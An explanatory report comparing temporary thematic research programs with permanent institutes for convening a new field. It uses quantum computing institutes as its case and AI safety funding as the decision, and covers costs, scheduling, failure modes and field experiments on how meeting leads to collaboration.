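# Temporary research programs or permanent institutes: how to convene a new scientific field, with quantum computing as the case and AI safety as the decision

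## What the two forms are and what they are meant to do

A thematic program brings researchers on one topic together in one place for weeks to months, after which they return to their employers. A standing institute employs or houses its own researchers in a field for years. Funders use both to bring a new scientific field together, usually when the people who could work on its problems are spread across different departments, read different journals and have little reason to meet. Quantum information science was at that stage in the 1990s and got both programs and standing institutes over the next two decades, so it is a fair case for comparing them.

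AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, also draws its people from several older disciplines, and its funders have to decide whether to fund temporary research programs or permanent institutes. The field has many newcomers and few people who can supervise them, so it matters a great deal which form makes better use of the supervisors.

### The quantum case in brief

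A quantum computer computes with the states of quantum systems, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits. Its basic unit is the qubit, which, unlike an ordinary bit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2^n numbers in general, or about a million billion for fifty qubits, so an ordinary computer that tries to simulate a large quantum system soon runs out of memory. The physicist Richard Feynman predicted in 1982 that such simulations would need quantum computers. However, reading out n qubits yields only n ordinary bits, so a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel before the readout, and people know how to do this only for some problems.

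Factoring turned out to be one of them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the prime factors of a whole number in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of digits. No known method for ordinary computers does that, and widely used encryption relies on the task being infeasible. By the late 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding quantum work at Caltech with cryptography in mind. Shor's result also attracted people who cared little about codes. John Preskill, a particle physicist at Caltech, had changed fields by the mid-1990s. Shamout's *Quantum's Hub* quotes him explaining that the algorithm meant that, because the world is quantum, there was a different line between the problems computers could solve and those they never would.

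Shor's algorithm was computer science, but only physicists could build the machine to run it. Qubits lose their state on slight contact with their surroundings, and correcting the resulting errors takes both coding theory and physics. Computer scientists and physicists also shared problems, often without knowing it. In a constraint satisfaction problem, many rules each restrict a few variables, and the task is to find values that break as few rules as possible. If each broken rule adds one unit of energy, the best set of values is the lowest-energy state, or ground state, of a physical system. Condensed matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, had long been looking for ground states of local Hamiltonians, which are energy functions whose terms each involve a few particles, and constraint satisfaction is a special case of that problem.

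Bay Area Science's talk notice *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* describes this link as the starting point of a subfield on which the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at Berkeley ran a program. A survey with the same title, *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014), includes a glossary of condensed matter terms for computer scientists. A field whose members need a glossary to read each other's work is a plausible candidate for a program that brings them together in one place for several months.

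### Who pays, how long people stay, who chooses and what is left

Thematic programs rely largely on participants' home employers to pay their salaries. At the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, invited participants get housing but generally no money for transport or daily expenses. At the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre in Cambridge, England, they may get a daily allowance towards food and lodging, at the organisers' discretion. Organisers are the researchers, usually from elsewhere, who propose a program, choose its theme and invite its participants. Neither institute lists a salary among its terms, so a professor who comes for two months presumably lives on pay from home. The exception is the program fellow, an early-career researcher whom the host pays to attend, usually for one semester. The Simons Institute (2025) advertised research fellowships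 for autumn 2026 alongside places for long-term visitors, who had to be past their postdoctoral years.

A standing institute pays its researchers itself or shares the cost with its host university. Caltech's Institute for Quantum Information (IQI), which began in 2000 with a federal grant, hired postdocs for years at a time. One of them, Guifré Vidal, stayed from 2001 to 2005.

Length of stay is hard to compare. A long-term participant is normally someone who stays for most of a program, as opposed to a visitor who comes for one workshop. KITP's *Program Policies and Planning Guide* requires only three weeks, although a program lasts two to four months according to a KITP (2023) call for proposals. The target is an average of 27 long-term participants a week. Over twelve weeks, that could mean 54 people who each stay for six weeks or 108 who each stay for three, which would be very different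 gatherings.

Abrahams (2019), writing as director of the Newton Institute, gave its yearly figures in *Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences*: over 500 programme participants, 1,500 workshop participants and around 25,000 participant days in total. If a workshop participant stays five days, we can similarly estimate that the average programme participant stays about five weeks. Many participants in a programme described as "a semester together" may therefore not be there for the whole semester.

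Outsiders propose the topic of a thematic program, and a board accepts or rejects it. KITP's *Program Proposal Guidelines* require commitments from at least three coordinators (organisers) and some sign that the wider community likes the idea. At the Newton Institute, a panel of mathematicians chooses the programs. In a standing institute, the founders fix the field and the staff pick their own problems within it, so whoever hires the staff also indirectly chooses the topics for years ahead. Vidal recalled that Preskill's method at IQI was to hire interesting young people and then leave them alone.

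When a program ends, the participants go home with some joint papers, new acquaintances and perhaps a list of open problems, and the host gives their offices to people working on something else. A standing institute still has its staff and students the next year, and in an experimental field it also has equipment. The University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) was still fitting out laboratories and a fabrication facility more than twenty years after its founding, according to its *Annual Report* (2024).

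### The host is permanent too

The Simons Institute combines the two forms by running temporary programs within a permanent institute. It has its own building on the Berkeley campus, a director and a scientific leadership that stays from year to year, but its research subjects change. In its opening semester, it ran one program on big data and another on real analysis in computer science, under three Berkeley professors (Begany, *The Future of Computing*, 2013). In SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012), the founding director, Richard Karp, expected about sixty scientists on site at any time, four of them permanent. Two of the four were to be senior scientists flexible enough to mentor people as the focus changed from semester to semester. Five years after the founding, more than 1,000 visiting scientists had taken part in the institute's programs,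 on subjects from genomics to quantum computing (Simons Foundation, *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute*, 2017).

An organisation of this sort is a host institute, a permanent body whose main work is to run a series of thematic programs on changing topics. KITP and the Newton Institute are also hosts. A funder is therefore choosing between permanent researchers in one field and a permanent host whose fields change. Both need a building, a director and steady money.

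Someone who wants a program on one field rarely needs to build an institute to host it. In *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, Kannan (2026) invited researchers anywhere in theoretical computer science and related areas to propose topics for autumn 2027 or later. They could ask for a semester, a full year, a summer cluster or, for the first time, a short intensive program within a semester. But an existing institute also has to serve other fields. KITP's advisory board tends to ask whether a community is large enough to fill a program, when it last came and, if the visit was recent, why it needs to return so soon. A field of twenty people may be rejected as too small, and a field that needs a meeting place every year will be rejected for returning too often.

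In practice, standing institutes also receive many visitors. Dave Bacon, a former IQI postdoc, remembered Preskill inviting practically everyone in quantum computing to give a talk, and IQC held nine workshops and 63 seminars in its 2023–24 year. Standing institutes differ from temporary programs in that some researchers stay and keep working on the field after the visitors leave.

### From a conference to a faculty group

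The cases can be ordered roughly by how long the same people stay on the same subject. The shortest is the three-day conference, where people present mostly finished work.

- KITP brings physicists together for two to four months, with no more than one or two formal talks a day so that they have time to work with each other.
- The Isaac Newton Institute runs two or three mathematics programmes side by side, each lasting between four weeks and six months with 20 to 30 participants working there at a time.
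- The Simons Institute usually runs two programs a semester, and its founders planned for sixteen postdocs among the sixty or so scientists taking part.
- IQI at Caltech kept postdocs for several years on one field while the rest of that field passed through as visitors.
- IQC at Waterloo, which dates from 2002, draws on three faculties of the university and supported 53 postdocs in 2023–24, while also recruiting professors of its own.

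The most permanent form is the tenured faculty group, whose members may work on the same subject until they retire. IQC is nearly as permanent. IQI was less permanent than its name suggests, because it depended on grants it had to win again. In 2011 Preskill and his colleague Jeff Kimble obtained new federal money, expanded the institute's scope to include experiments, and renamed it the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter.

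### What convening is for, and what one could count

Funders hope that either form will do some mixture of three things: start collaborations, recruit people and set the agenda.

Collaboration here means that people who were not working together start to do so. An observer could count the pairs of participants whose first joint paper came after they met at the program or institute, and how many of those pairs are from different disciplines. Institutes mostly report figures that are easier to collect. Abrahams reported around 350 papers over a four-year grant cycle whose authors acknowledged the Newton Institute, or about one for every six participants if 500 came each year. The Institute for Quantum Computing (IQC) reported 178 papers for 2023–24, 64.3% of them with international co-authors, and more than 187 ongoing collaborations. The two paper totals are not comparable, because IQC counts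 what its members publish, wherever the idea came from, while the Newton Institute counts only papers whose authors acknowledge it. Neither total shows what would have happened without the program or institute, and two specialists in the same narrow topic might well have met at the next conference.

Recruitment means that a researcher enters the field and is still in it years later. One could measure it by listing the participants who had published nothing in the field before they came and checking after five years how many still publish or work in it. Keeping participants employed is difficult for a program, because a fellow whose semester ends in December needs a salary in January. Some funders could cover the gap with a bridging post, a salaried position of a few years that lets a participant stay in the new field. Standing institutes already have such positions and can point to results.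 IQC has 40 alumni who are now faculty members at universities around the world, and Preskill has named Vidal, Patrick Hayden and Frank Verstraete among the young people at IQI in the early 2000s who now lead research in quantum information. These examples include only successes, so they would be more informative alongside the number of people who passed through and a rough estimate of how many would have become quantum researchers anyway.

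Agenda-setting means changing which problems a field works on. One could measure it by comparing a topic's share of the field's papers before and after a program, or by counting how many people who did not attend took up the open problems that participants posed. Hosts make large claims about agenda-setting. CMUP's *six-month INI research programme* (2023), a notice of the Newton Institute's call for proposals, describes the long programmes as a chance for a field to set its future research agenda and build new communities. Lars Bildsten, KITP's director, told an interviewer for KITP (2021) that a field can move in new directions when everyone active on a problem argues about it for months.

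He may be right, but the 2020 program on gravity and black hole entropy that the same article describes at length does not settle the matter. The breakthrough in that area, the discovery of replica wormholes, came in 2019, and many of the discoverers then went to KITP. One would expect this order, because the board asks whether the time is ripe for each proposal. Papers on a ripe topic will often multiply after a program even if the program had no effect, so a fair test would compare the topics the board accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

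## What each form takes to set up and run

A thematic program takes about two years to arrange and runs for a few months, and most of its organisers have jobs elsewhere. Volunteers from across theoretical computer science organise the Simons Institute's programs, according to *Simons Institute Gets Another Decade* (2020), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A standing institute takes fewer steps to open, since it needs only a director, a grant and a few rooms, but it must raise money for salaries again every few years.

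### A thematic program, from proposal to reunion

Researchers who wanted to run a KITP program in the 2027–28 academic year had to submit a short pre-proposal by 17 October 2025. KITP's *Submit a Program Pre-Proposal* asks for three or four organisers, a page on the topic and why a program would help with it, and the names of about twenty people of the kind the organisers hope to attract. The organisers are not to contact those people yet, because the list only shows the board what sort of gathering they have in mind.

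Proposers also choose which of KITP's eight subfield committees will review the idea first, and they may add a second. There are committees for gravity and biophysics but none for quantum information or computer science, so a quantum information proposal would have to go to a committee such as atomic physics or condensed matter. KITP warns that it may decline an excellent proposal if it receives too many others in the same subfield. A proposal from a new field that sits between established ones may therefore be declined because of how many proposals a neighbouring field submitted.

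Proposers hear by early January whether to write a full proposal, and the board makes its preliminary decisions in February. A full proposal contains a scientific case of at most three pages, a plan for recruiting participants and a head count. For the head count, KITP tells organisers to circulate a draft and ask colleagues whether they would be interested in staying for three weeks or longer. No one has to commit, so the answers probably overstate how many will come, but organisers can learn from a poor response at this stage without losing much.

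The Simons Institute has a shorter lead time. Kannan set a deadline of 15 June 2026 for programs that could start in autumn 2027, about fourteen months later, and encouraged proposers to discuss their topic with the institute's leadership first. The new short intensive format has the same deadline, so it is no quicker to arrange. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), KITP has a faster option. It accepts proposals at any time for rapid-response workshops, which bring a small group together for one to three weeks within six months of the proposal.

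Once KITP accepts a program, the organisers look for participants, check the publications of applicants they do not know, recommend whom to invite and for which weeks, and ask again when people's plans change. A call for proposals in KITP's *News Archive* required organisers to spend most of the program in residence. KITP warns in its current guidelines that a program will fail unless at least one well-organised organiser is there all the time, and in its experience the best programs have two or three such organisers. For a twelve-week program, that is 24 to 36 weeks of established researchers' time, on top of the preparation. KITP pays for the organisers' travel.

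People have to decide early whether to apply to a research program. The five organisers of KITP's 2001 quantum program, including Carlton Caves and David DiVincenzo, closed applications on 12 January, seven months before the program opened on 13 August. It ended on 20 December. The program's notice, *Quantum Information*, promised long-term participants help with travel and living expenses, depending on their needs and the funds available. KITP now covers housing but usually little else, which makes attending harder for people without grants than it was under the 2001 terms.

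Today KITP sends invitations six to twelve months ahead. It gets more applications than it can accept, and its organisers consider how well applicants can share knowledge and talk to people in other subfields, and how long they can stay. So someone free for two months may get a place ahead of a more distinguished colleague who can spare only a week.

Organisers fill the program week by week, using a spreadsheet with a row for each applicant and a column for each week. KITP wants eight to ten key people, identified at the proposal stage, to form the core. It advises having at most thirty participants in any week, with no more than two on short visits, and prefers that short visits go to people who can't stay longer for family reasons. Up to five affiliates, mostly graduate students whose supervisors are participating, can also attend each week.

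These rules do not guarantee long stays. The largest program in KITP's latest annual report was on particle theory and had 133 participants over fourteen weeks. If it kept to thirty people a week, the average participant stayed about three weeks, the shortest stay that KITP counts as long-term.

Program fellows apply on a separate calendar. The Simons Institute's call for autumn 2025, *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2025* (2024), appeared on 8 November 2024 with a deadline of 15 December, about eight months before the semester. Under the 2017–18 terms, described in *Research Fellowships at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing* (Sinclair, 2016), fellows could be at most six years past their PhD, come for one or both semesters, and already hold a postdoc or junior faculty post. Another call from the same round, the Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowship*,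 encouraged people who held or expected postdocs elsewhere to apply.

This arrangement suits the host because fellows on leave from a longer job have a salary to go back to when the semester ends. KITP also hosts graduate students for six months, with their travel and local costs paid.

A program that mixes disciplines usually opens with tutorials, which the Simons Institute calls a boot camp. Sandy Irani, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, gave a 59-minute lecture at the boot camp for a quantum program. According to Class Central's listing, *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem*, she covered both ground states, which physicists know well, and membership in NP, the class of problems whose solutions an ordinary computer can check quickly. Attending the same lecture gives physicists and computer scientists shared definitions for their later discussions.

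Workshops come next, and they also bring in people who cannot stay for the whole program. The Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), a host institute at UCLA, follows a typical pattern. One of its long programs, which the Eindhoven mathematician Oliver Tse helped to organise, opened with a week of tutorials. According to IPAM's *What's New* (2025), the program took a year to plan and had forty visiting researchers and four week-long workshops. KITP holds only one optional conference of four or five days. In 2001 it ran on 4–7 December, in the seventeenth week of nineteen, so that participants had months of work to report and a reason to stay into December.

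The programs deliberately leave the rest of the time unscheduled. KITP's limit of one or two talks a day seems to hold in practice, since the particle theory program had 107 talks in fourteen weeks, about one and a half per working day. In the Computational Complexity post, a researcher who could manage only a week at the Simons Institute says he chose one without a workshop because he thought the institute was at its best when researchers just talked, worked and socialised together.

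Some programs meet again. In summer 2024 the Simons Institute held an extended reunion for its program on the theoretical foundations of computer systems. Quantum computing returned in 2021 as a summer cluster, with Irani among its organisers. A reunion needs no new recruitment and little preparation, and it is a convenient time to ask participants what came of the work they began together.

### A standing institute, from the first grant to the next

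Caltech's Institute for Quantum Information (IQI) began with a workshop. In 1999 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, asked John Preskill, Jeff Kimble and others to organise the workshop on the promise of quantum information. Preskill said in an interview with Caltech that he presented the field as a new way to study fundamental physics, which suited the NSF because it funds curiosity-driven research. The following year the NSF awarded Caltech $5 million over five years for an institute.

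Preskill and Kimble had proposed an institute for both theory and experiment, but IQI opened in autumn 2000 as a theory institute only. It could begin almost at once because theorists need desks, not laboratories. IQI had no space of its own, so Richard Murray, who chaired Caltech's engineering division, found it room in two of the division's buildings, where it stayed until a new building opened in 2009. Preskill was not sure what the institute would have done without Murray.

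Caltech announced that Preskill would direct the institute with two co-investigators, Kimble and the control theorist John Doyle, and named five other professors as participants. All eight already worked at Caltech, so the institute did not have to hire senior researchers and could spend its money on visitors and on postdocs and graduate students who wanted to enter the field. A university without eight interested professors would have had to start with several faculty searches, which can take years and commit the university for decades.

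To renew IQI, Preskill, Kimble and the experimentalist Jim Eisenstein campaigned for a larger quantum initiative at Caltech, with more experiments. A gift from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation gave them enough money to start and encouraged them to apply for an NSF Physics Frontiers Center. The NSF planned to open one or two new centres and received more than fifty proposals, so the average applicant had at most a four per cent chance. They won in 2011, and IQI became part of the Institute for Quantum Information and Matter.

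The new centre's first grant cycle ran for six years. Many of Caltech's current quantum faculty arrived from 2012 onwards, and Preskill thinks that having a coherent centre helped to attract them, although he notes that a federal grant does not directly pay for faculty hiring. If he is right, the grant's most lasting effect is the faculty it helped bring in, because the university keeps paying them whether or not the centre wins another grant.

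### What a host needs, and why one added a quantum group

A host institute has much the same needs as a standing institute, plus housing. Since 2017, KITP's visitors have lived in a residence built for them with a $65 million gift from the investor Charlie Munger. Before that, visitors and staff had to search Santa Barbara's expensive housing market. KITP is raising money for a second building for its postdocs and graduate fellows, and expects to open it in 2028.

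KITP's own research staff is small, with a director who is also a professor at the university, a deputy director, some faculty and a changing group of postdocs. In autumn 2023, Bildsten reported that eight postdocs had left and six had arrived. The founders had planned for long visits. *UC Santa Barbara site of National Science Foundation institute for theoretical physics* (1979), a press notice, announced about thirty visitors at a time, from postdocs to full professors, who would stay for between six months and five years. KITP now normally asks for three weeks, perhaps because very few established physicists can leave home for a year.

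The Simons Institute has moved a little toward permanence. By 2021 it had a Research Pod in Quantum Computing, a group that operates between programs as well as during them, and Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley computer scientist, was its director for quantum computing. The Simons Institute's *Summer Cluster in Quantum Computation* (2021), the description of a recorded discussion among organisers, lists the pod as producer and the Department of Energy and the NSF as funders, through two larger quantum research awards.

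The pod may exist because federal agencies were by then funding quantum research through large multi-year awards, which a semester program cannot easily spend. Vazirani was also co-director of a quantum institute led from Berkeley, and SciTechDaily quoted him as saying that useful quantum algorithms would require a completely new way of thinking, which is unlikely to be developed in a semester. If the pod employs postdocs for two or three years, it also provides the bridging posts that programs lack, though only while the federal awards last.

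### What the money buys

Lipton (2012), in *A Thank-You to Jim Simons*, welcomed a $60 million award from the Simons Foundation to create the institute at Berkeley. He sat on its outside advisory board and pointed out that bids for such centres take a huge amount of time and hard work. Universities that lose also do this work. The Computational Complexity post is by a member of a Chicago team that reached the final round in 2011 and lost.

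Amy Ambrose, the institute's senior development director, told The Daily Californian that the $60 million kept the institute running for its first decade. That is $6 million a year, or $1.5 million per program at two programs a semester. The institute also runs several summer programs. If we count three of those a year as half a program each, the figure falls to about $1.1 million. Each program includes about 80 people, so the foundation paid roughly $14,000 to $19,000 per participant.

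These are averages, and the true cost of a program could be well above or below them. The $60 million also covered the director, the staff and the early years, before the institute was full, so one extra program would have cost much less than $1.1 million. But the institute has had other income, such as federal money for quantum computing, and any of it spent on programs should be added to the cost.

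The largest omission is probably the salaries that participants' home employers pay. Valdosta State University's *Simons Foundation Accepting Applications for Fellowships in Mathematics and Theoretical Physics* describes grants of up to $100,000 to free a professor from teaching and administration for up to a semester, which gives an indication of what those salaries are worth. If twenty of a program's eighty people are professors who stay for the whole semester on full pay, then at $100,000 per professor their universities contribute $2 million, more than the foundation does. A program looks cheap to its funder partly because other institutions pay its most expensive participants.

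The foundation renewed its support in 2020 with $35.5 million for the decade from 2022 to June 2032. That is about 40 per cent less than the first grant, before inflation, or roughly $0.9 million for each semester program. Kindora, a database of foundation grants, lists a payment of $3.75 million for 2025, close to a tenth of the total. The institute needed other money to keep its size. In 2023 Simons Foundation International, a separate charity of the same family, gave it $40 million and promised to match up to $25 million from other donors, which would bring the package to $90 million if they give the full amount. Inside Philanthropy's *Jim and Marilyn Simons Just Doubled a Public University's Endowment* notes that this charity tends to support institutions' general running costs, while the Simons Foundation prefers individual projects and researchers. A host institute badly needs money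 for running costs because it has to pay its staff between programs.

KITP grew more slowly, on public money. The NSF initially provided about $1 million a year for five years to cover visiting scientists and operating expenses. *Kavli Endows ITP* (Feder, 2002) reports that by 2002 the annual budget was roughly $5 million, from the NSF and the university, and that the businessman Fred Kavli had given $7.5 million. Gifts from Kavli and his foundation had reached $22.6 million by 2021. The NSF's latest five-year grant, from 2023, is worth $18.3 million and pays for programs, conferences and many of the staff.

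The table sets the main awards side by side. The last column adjusts them roughly for US consumer prices since the year each began.

| Institute and start of award | Award | Per year | Per year in 2023 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITP, 1979 | about $5M over 5 years | $1.0M | $4.2M |
| IQI, 2000 | $5M over 5 years | $1.0M | $1.8M |
| Simons Institute, 2012 | $60M over 10 years | $6.0M | $8.0M |
| Simons Institute, 2022 | $35.5M over 10 years | $3.6M | $3.7M |
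| KITP, 2023 | $18.3M over 5 years | $3.7M | $3.7M |

After inflation, the NSF pays KITP slightly less than it did in 1979, when the plan was for thirty visitors at a time. KITP now has about seventy people in residence, and in its latest reporting year it ran thirteen programs with 772 participants. The grant comes to less than $300,000 per program, a fraction of the Simons Institute's figure. But many KITP programs are shorter and smaller, and the grant figure leaves out the large subsidy from the residence. Spread over thirty years, the $65 million gift alone comes to more than $2 million a year.

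In 2023 prices, a semester program at the Simons Institute in its first decade cost the foundation between $1.4 million and $2 million, and IQI cost the NSF about $1.8 million a year. One program therefore cost its funder about as much as a year of a small theory institute. Both also had help that these figures leave out. Caltech, for example, provided IQI with eight professors and its rooms. An experimental institute would cost far more. A group that can get its program accepted by an existing host may have to raise very little itself, less than any standing institute would need.

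### How each goes wrong, and the early signs

The most common problem with a program is that the people it most needs cannot leave home. The Computational Complexity post recounts how its writer became a department chair just as the Simons Institute opened and never managed a semester there in eight years. Ambrose hoped that the 2023 gift would help scientists who stay away because they have small children or an elderly parent to care for. Travel money is also a problem. After the Simons Foundation had given KITP $2.5 million over five years to help with visits, David Gross, then KITP's director, told the Daily Nexus, a student newspaper, that KITP was totally unable to pay people to come.

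Hosts can remove some of these obstacles. KITP houses visitors' partners and children, offers money for family support and has facilities for teaching remotely. But it cannot run a visitor's department or laboratory while they are away, and the people with those duties tend to be senior. A program can therefore fill all its places and still have too few participants able to supervise the rest.

Organisers can spot this when replies to invitations arrive, at least several months before the start, by comparing the weeks they offered each senior invitee with the weeks accepted. If the eight or ten key people have all cut their stays to a fortnight, the program has lost its core, but there may still be time to pay for replacement teaching or switch to a shorter format. Moving online is a weaker remedy. KITP ran its programs by video during the pandemic, and its deputy director, Mark Bowick, told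 KITP that participation was extraordinarily high but that nothing would ever replace a live program.

Many participants may also come only for the workshops. In a fifteen-week program, for example, twenty people might stay throughout and sixty others might come for one workshop each. The host could truthfully report eighty participants, but only twenty would be there in a week with no workshop, and the program would in effect be a series of conferences with a small research group attached. KITP's limit on short visits is meant to prevent this. Hosts without such a limit can check bookings for the weeks with no workshop, and the most useful single figure for a funder is the average attendance in those weeks.

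A program also suffers if its organisers stay away. KITP's board asks of every proposal whether the organisers, who have other jobs, will really show up. A calendar with no organiser listed for some weeks is a warning sign.

Both forms can run out of money when a grant ends. A standing institute is more exposed because it promises people jobs lasting several years. If it hires a postdoc for three years at the start of the fourth year of a five-year grant, the postdoc's third year depends on a renewal the institute has not yet won. A host institute makes shorter promises to individuals but accepts programs far in advance. KITP's board chose programs for 2027–28 in February 2026, and the present NSF grant runs out in August 2028. If the board keeps to the same schedule, it will choose the 2028–29 programs early in 2027, before it can know whether the grant will continue. The Simons Institute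 had more margin. It secured funding for its second decade in 2020, two years before the first ended.

Even a renewed grant may not arrive. On 30 and 31 July 2025 the US government suspended about 800 research grants at UCLA, which stopped all spending on them (Daily Bruin, 2025). On 1 August IPAM (2025) announced that the NSF had renewed its support for five years. The mathematician Terence Tao, IPAM's new director of special projects, told the Washington Post that the institute's reserves would last a few months at most and that he had been meeting donors in what he called emergency fundraising mode. On 12 August a court ordered the NSF to restore its UCLA grants, but IPAM still could not get its money, according to NetEase's report of the interview.

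IPAM's reserves were too small for a host that needs a year to plan a program. One useful warning sign is that an institute's longest promise, to a postdoc or a group of organisers, runs past the date its guaranteed money ends. That date can mislead, because governments pay in instalments. The NSF committed $2.5 million of KITP's current $18.3 million grant at the start and later raised the committed total to $10.1 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards.

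An endowment would remove the problem, but replacing KITP's NSF grant would take about $80 million, assuming a payout of 4.5 per cent a year. KITP is starting with smaller endowments for the salaries of its postdocs and graduate fellows. Gross wanted private money for a different reason. He told Feder that five-year funding cycles cannot easily accommodate unexpected breakthroughs, so even an institute that always wins its renewals may be unable to respond to them quickly.

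Dependence on one director is harder to measure. UC Berkeley's *Director and Full Professor*, the 2024 advertisement for a new head of the Simons Institute, lists four duties: identifying important topics, overseeing staff and operations, leading fundraising, and attracting leaders and participants from around the world. Few people are good at all four, and those who are have other offers. Berkeley tried to make the job safer by attaching a tenured chair to a renewable five-year term, so that a director who steps down is still a professor. Even so, the institute had an interim director, Venkatesan Guruswami, at the time of the 2023 gift, and the university was advertising for a permanent one in autumn 2024.

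KITP has had at least four directors since 1979 and has kept the same form and main funder throughout. IQI and its successor have had only one director, Preskill. He chose the young people, argued the case to the NSF and was still director when he gave Caltech his account of the institute's history, so nobody knows how well it would do under someone else. Before a director leaves, a funder can get some idea of how an institute would do under a new one by asking who else there has recruited a senior visitor or negotiated a grant.

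## Collaboration: what meeting for a semester changes and what lasting proximity adds

Scientists mostly work with people they already know. To judge whether a stranger would make a good partner, a researcher has to learn about the person's skills, current work and availability, and whether the two of them would get on. Publications reveal little of this, and few people will spend hours finding out about someone who will probably be unsuitable. Economists call this effort a search cost, and it may prevent many useful partnerships from starting.

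Programs and institutes both make collaborators easier to find by putting people in one place. A program brings many people together briefly, while an institute keeps fewer people together for years. To compare them, we need to know how much contact two people need before they start a project, and whether they can continue it after they separate.

### What ninety minutes or three days can do

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, tested the first point by randomising who met whom at Harvard Medical School. In early 2012, 402 researchers came to one of three evening meetings, which they had to attend to apply for medical imaging grants. The experimenters randomly assigned each researcher to one of four rooms of 28 to 43 people for 90 minutes. Half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas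 while the other half walked round, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information and differed only in whom they had been able to meet.

Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms (0.28% against 0.16%). For comparison, any two faculty members at the school have a 0.06% chance of publishing together in a given year. The numbers are small: 19 same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway. The effect is significant at the 5% or the 10% level, depending on the statistical model. Most participants also stuck with partners from outside the meetings, and 148 of the 224 applications included only one person who had attended.

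The meetings seem to have worked best for people with something in common. Eleven of the 19 same-room pairs worked in the same clinical area, compared with nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) later studied 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical research symposium, using electronic badges to record who talked to whom. According to the paper's published summary, scientists learn from each other and collaborate more effectively when they share some interests, but those in the same field may see each other as competitors. If that holds elsewhere, a program for computer scientists and physicists who study the same ground states from different sides has about the right mix of shared interests and different fields.

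Smaller groups appear to have much larger effects. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a US nonprofit funder, runs three-day conferences called Scialogs, each for about fifty early-career scientists and ten senior ones. The organisers assign everyone to discussion groups of about ten and to small groups of three or four. On the last day the participants form teams of two to four and write grant proposals, and the funder supports five to eight of them. Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, analysed four of these conferences with 254 participants. They measured contact by dividing the length of each session by the number of people in it, since two people in a large group hear less of each other. Pairs on the same proposal had 63% more contact than other pairs, which is equivalent to only about fifteen extra minutes in a group of four.

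Zajdela and colleagues tested whether the organisers of one conference had just grouped people who would have teamed up anyway. They compared the real schedule with 2,500 alternatives that the organisers' software had rated about as highly. If contact made no difference, the pairs who eventually collaborated should have had about as much contact under the alternatives. They had more under the real schedule than under over 99% of the alternatives, and the few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real schedule. Among pairs who had not known each other beforehand, sharing a small group multiplied the odds of a joint proposal by 8.7, from 0.017 to 0.15. However, the amount of contact had no significant effect on which proposals won funding, so it is unclear whether the groups also produced better teams.

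Zajdela and colleagues also modelled how a pair comes to collaborate. In the simplest version, the probability P that two people will team up rises while they interact and falls while they do not:

dP/dt = S (I/I_max)(1 − P) − W P (1 − I/I_max)

Here I is the current intensity of their interaction, I_max is its highest possible value, and S and W are the rates at which the link strengthens and weakens. When contact stops, P falls back towards zero.

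The version they preferred adds memory. Each pair now has two stable levels of P, a low one where everybody starts and a higher one for people who remember each other, separated by a barrier. Interaction lowers the barrier, which disappears above a critical intensity. If P gets close enough to the higher level before the session ends, it stays high afterwards. Because intensity depends on group size, an hour in a group of four might get a pair over the barrier, while any number of hours in the same lecture hall might not.

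This model fitted the data from all four conferences better than seven simpler models did. Its lead was smallest at an astrophysics conference, where participants knew each other best beforehand. There, a model that used only prior acquaintance did almost as well, and the effect of contact was too weak to be statistically significant. We should therefore expect less from bringing together a community that already meets every year.

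In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) compared 52 trios from the same four conferences that wrote a proposal together with 113,908 possible trios that did not. Half an hour together in a group of three was associated with a 22-fold increase in the odds of a joint proposal. If only two of the three had met, the same amount of contact was associated with a 2.4-fold increase. In their model, a trio with no contact has odds of about one in 20,000, so the odds after half an hour together are still only about one in 900. Zajdela and Landry do not claim to have shown causation. Still, a project that needs three kinds of expertise may have a better chance if the organisers put all three people in one room than if they rely on a chain of introductions.

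At both Harvard and the Scialogs, money was available for people who applied together, and the researchers counted joint proposals. A cancelled conference provided evidence about published papers. In 2012 a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to call off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start. In *Lost in the storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018) used data on 17,467 academics to compare changes in co-authorship among the meeting's participants with changes among participants in a rival meeting that the storm did not affect. The cancellation made an academic 16% less likely to write an article with another participant. A Times Higher Education news report on the study, also titled *Lost in the storm*, put the loss at 76 papers, or roughly one for every forty of the 3,000 or so people who usually attend.

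Campos and colleagues found that collaborations among people who attended the same conference were associated with more successful papers. The association was strongest when the team was new or its members worked in different places. This part of the study did not use random assignment, so better teams may have been more likely to attend conferences.

Leaving aside the trios, for which nobody has shown causation, the effects range from an 8.7-fold increase in a pair's odds of a joint proposal, after a session in a group of three or four, to a modest change in co-authorship from a meeting of 3,000. We cannot rank them exactly, because a proposal takes an afternoon and an article can take years. But the pattern is consistent with the effect coming from conversation in small groups, since most people at a large conference never talk to each other. At Harvard, sharing a room significantly affected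 who applied together, but coming on the same evening did not.

### What years in the same building add

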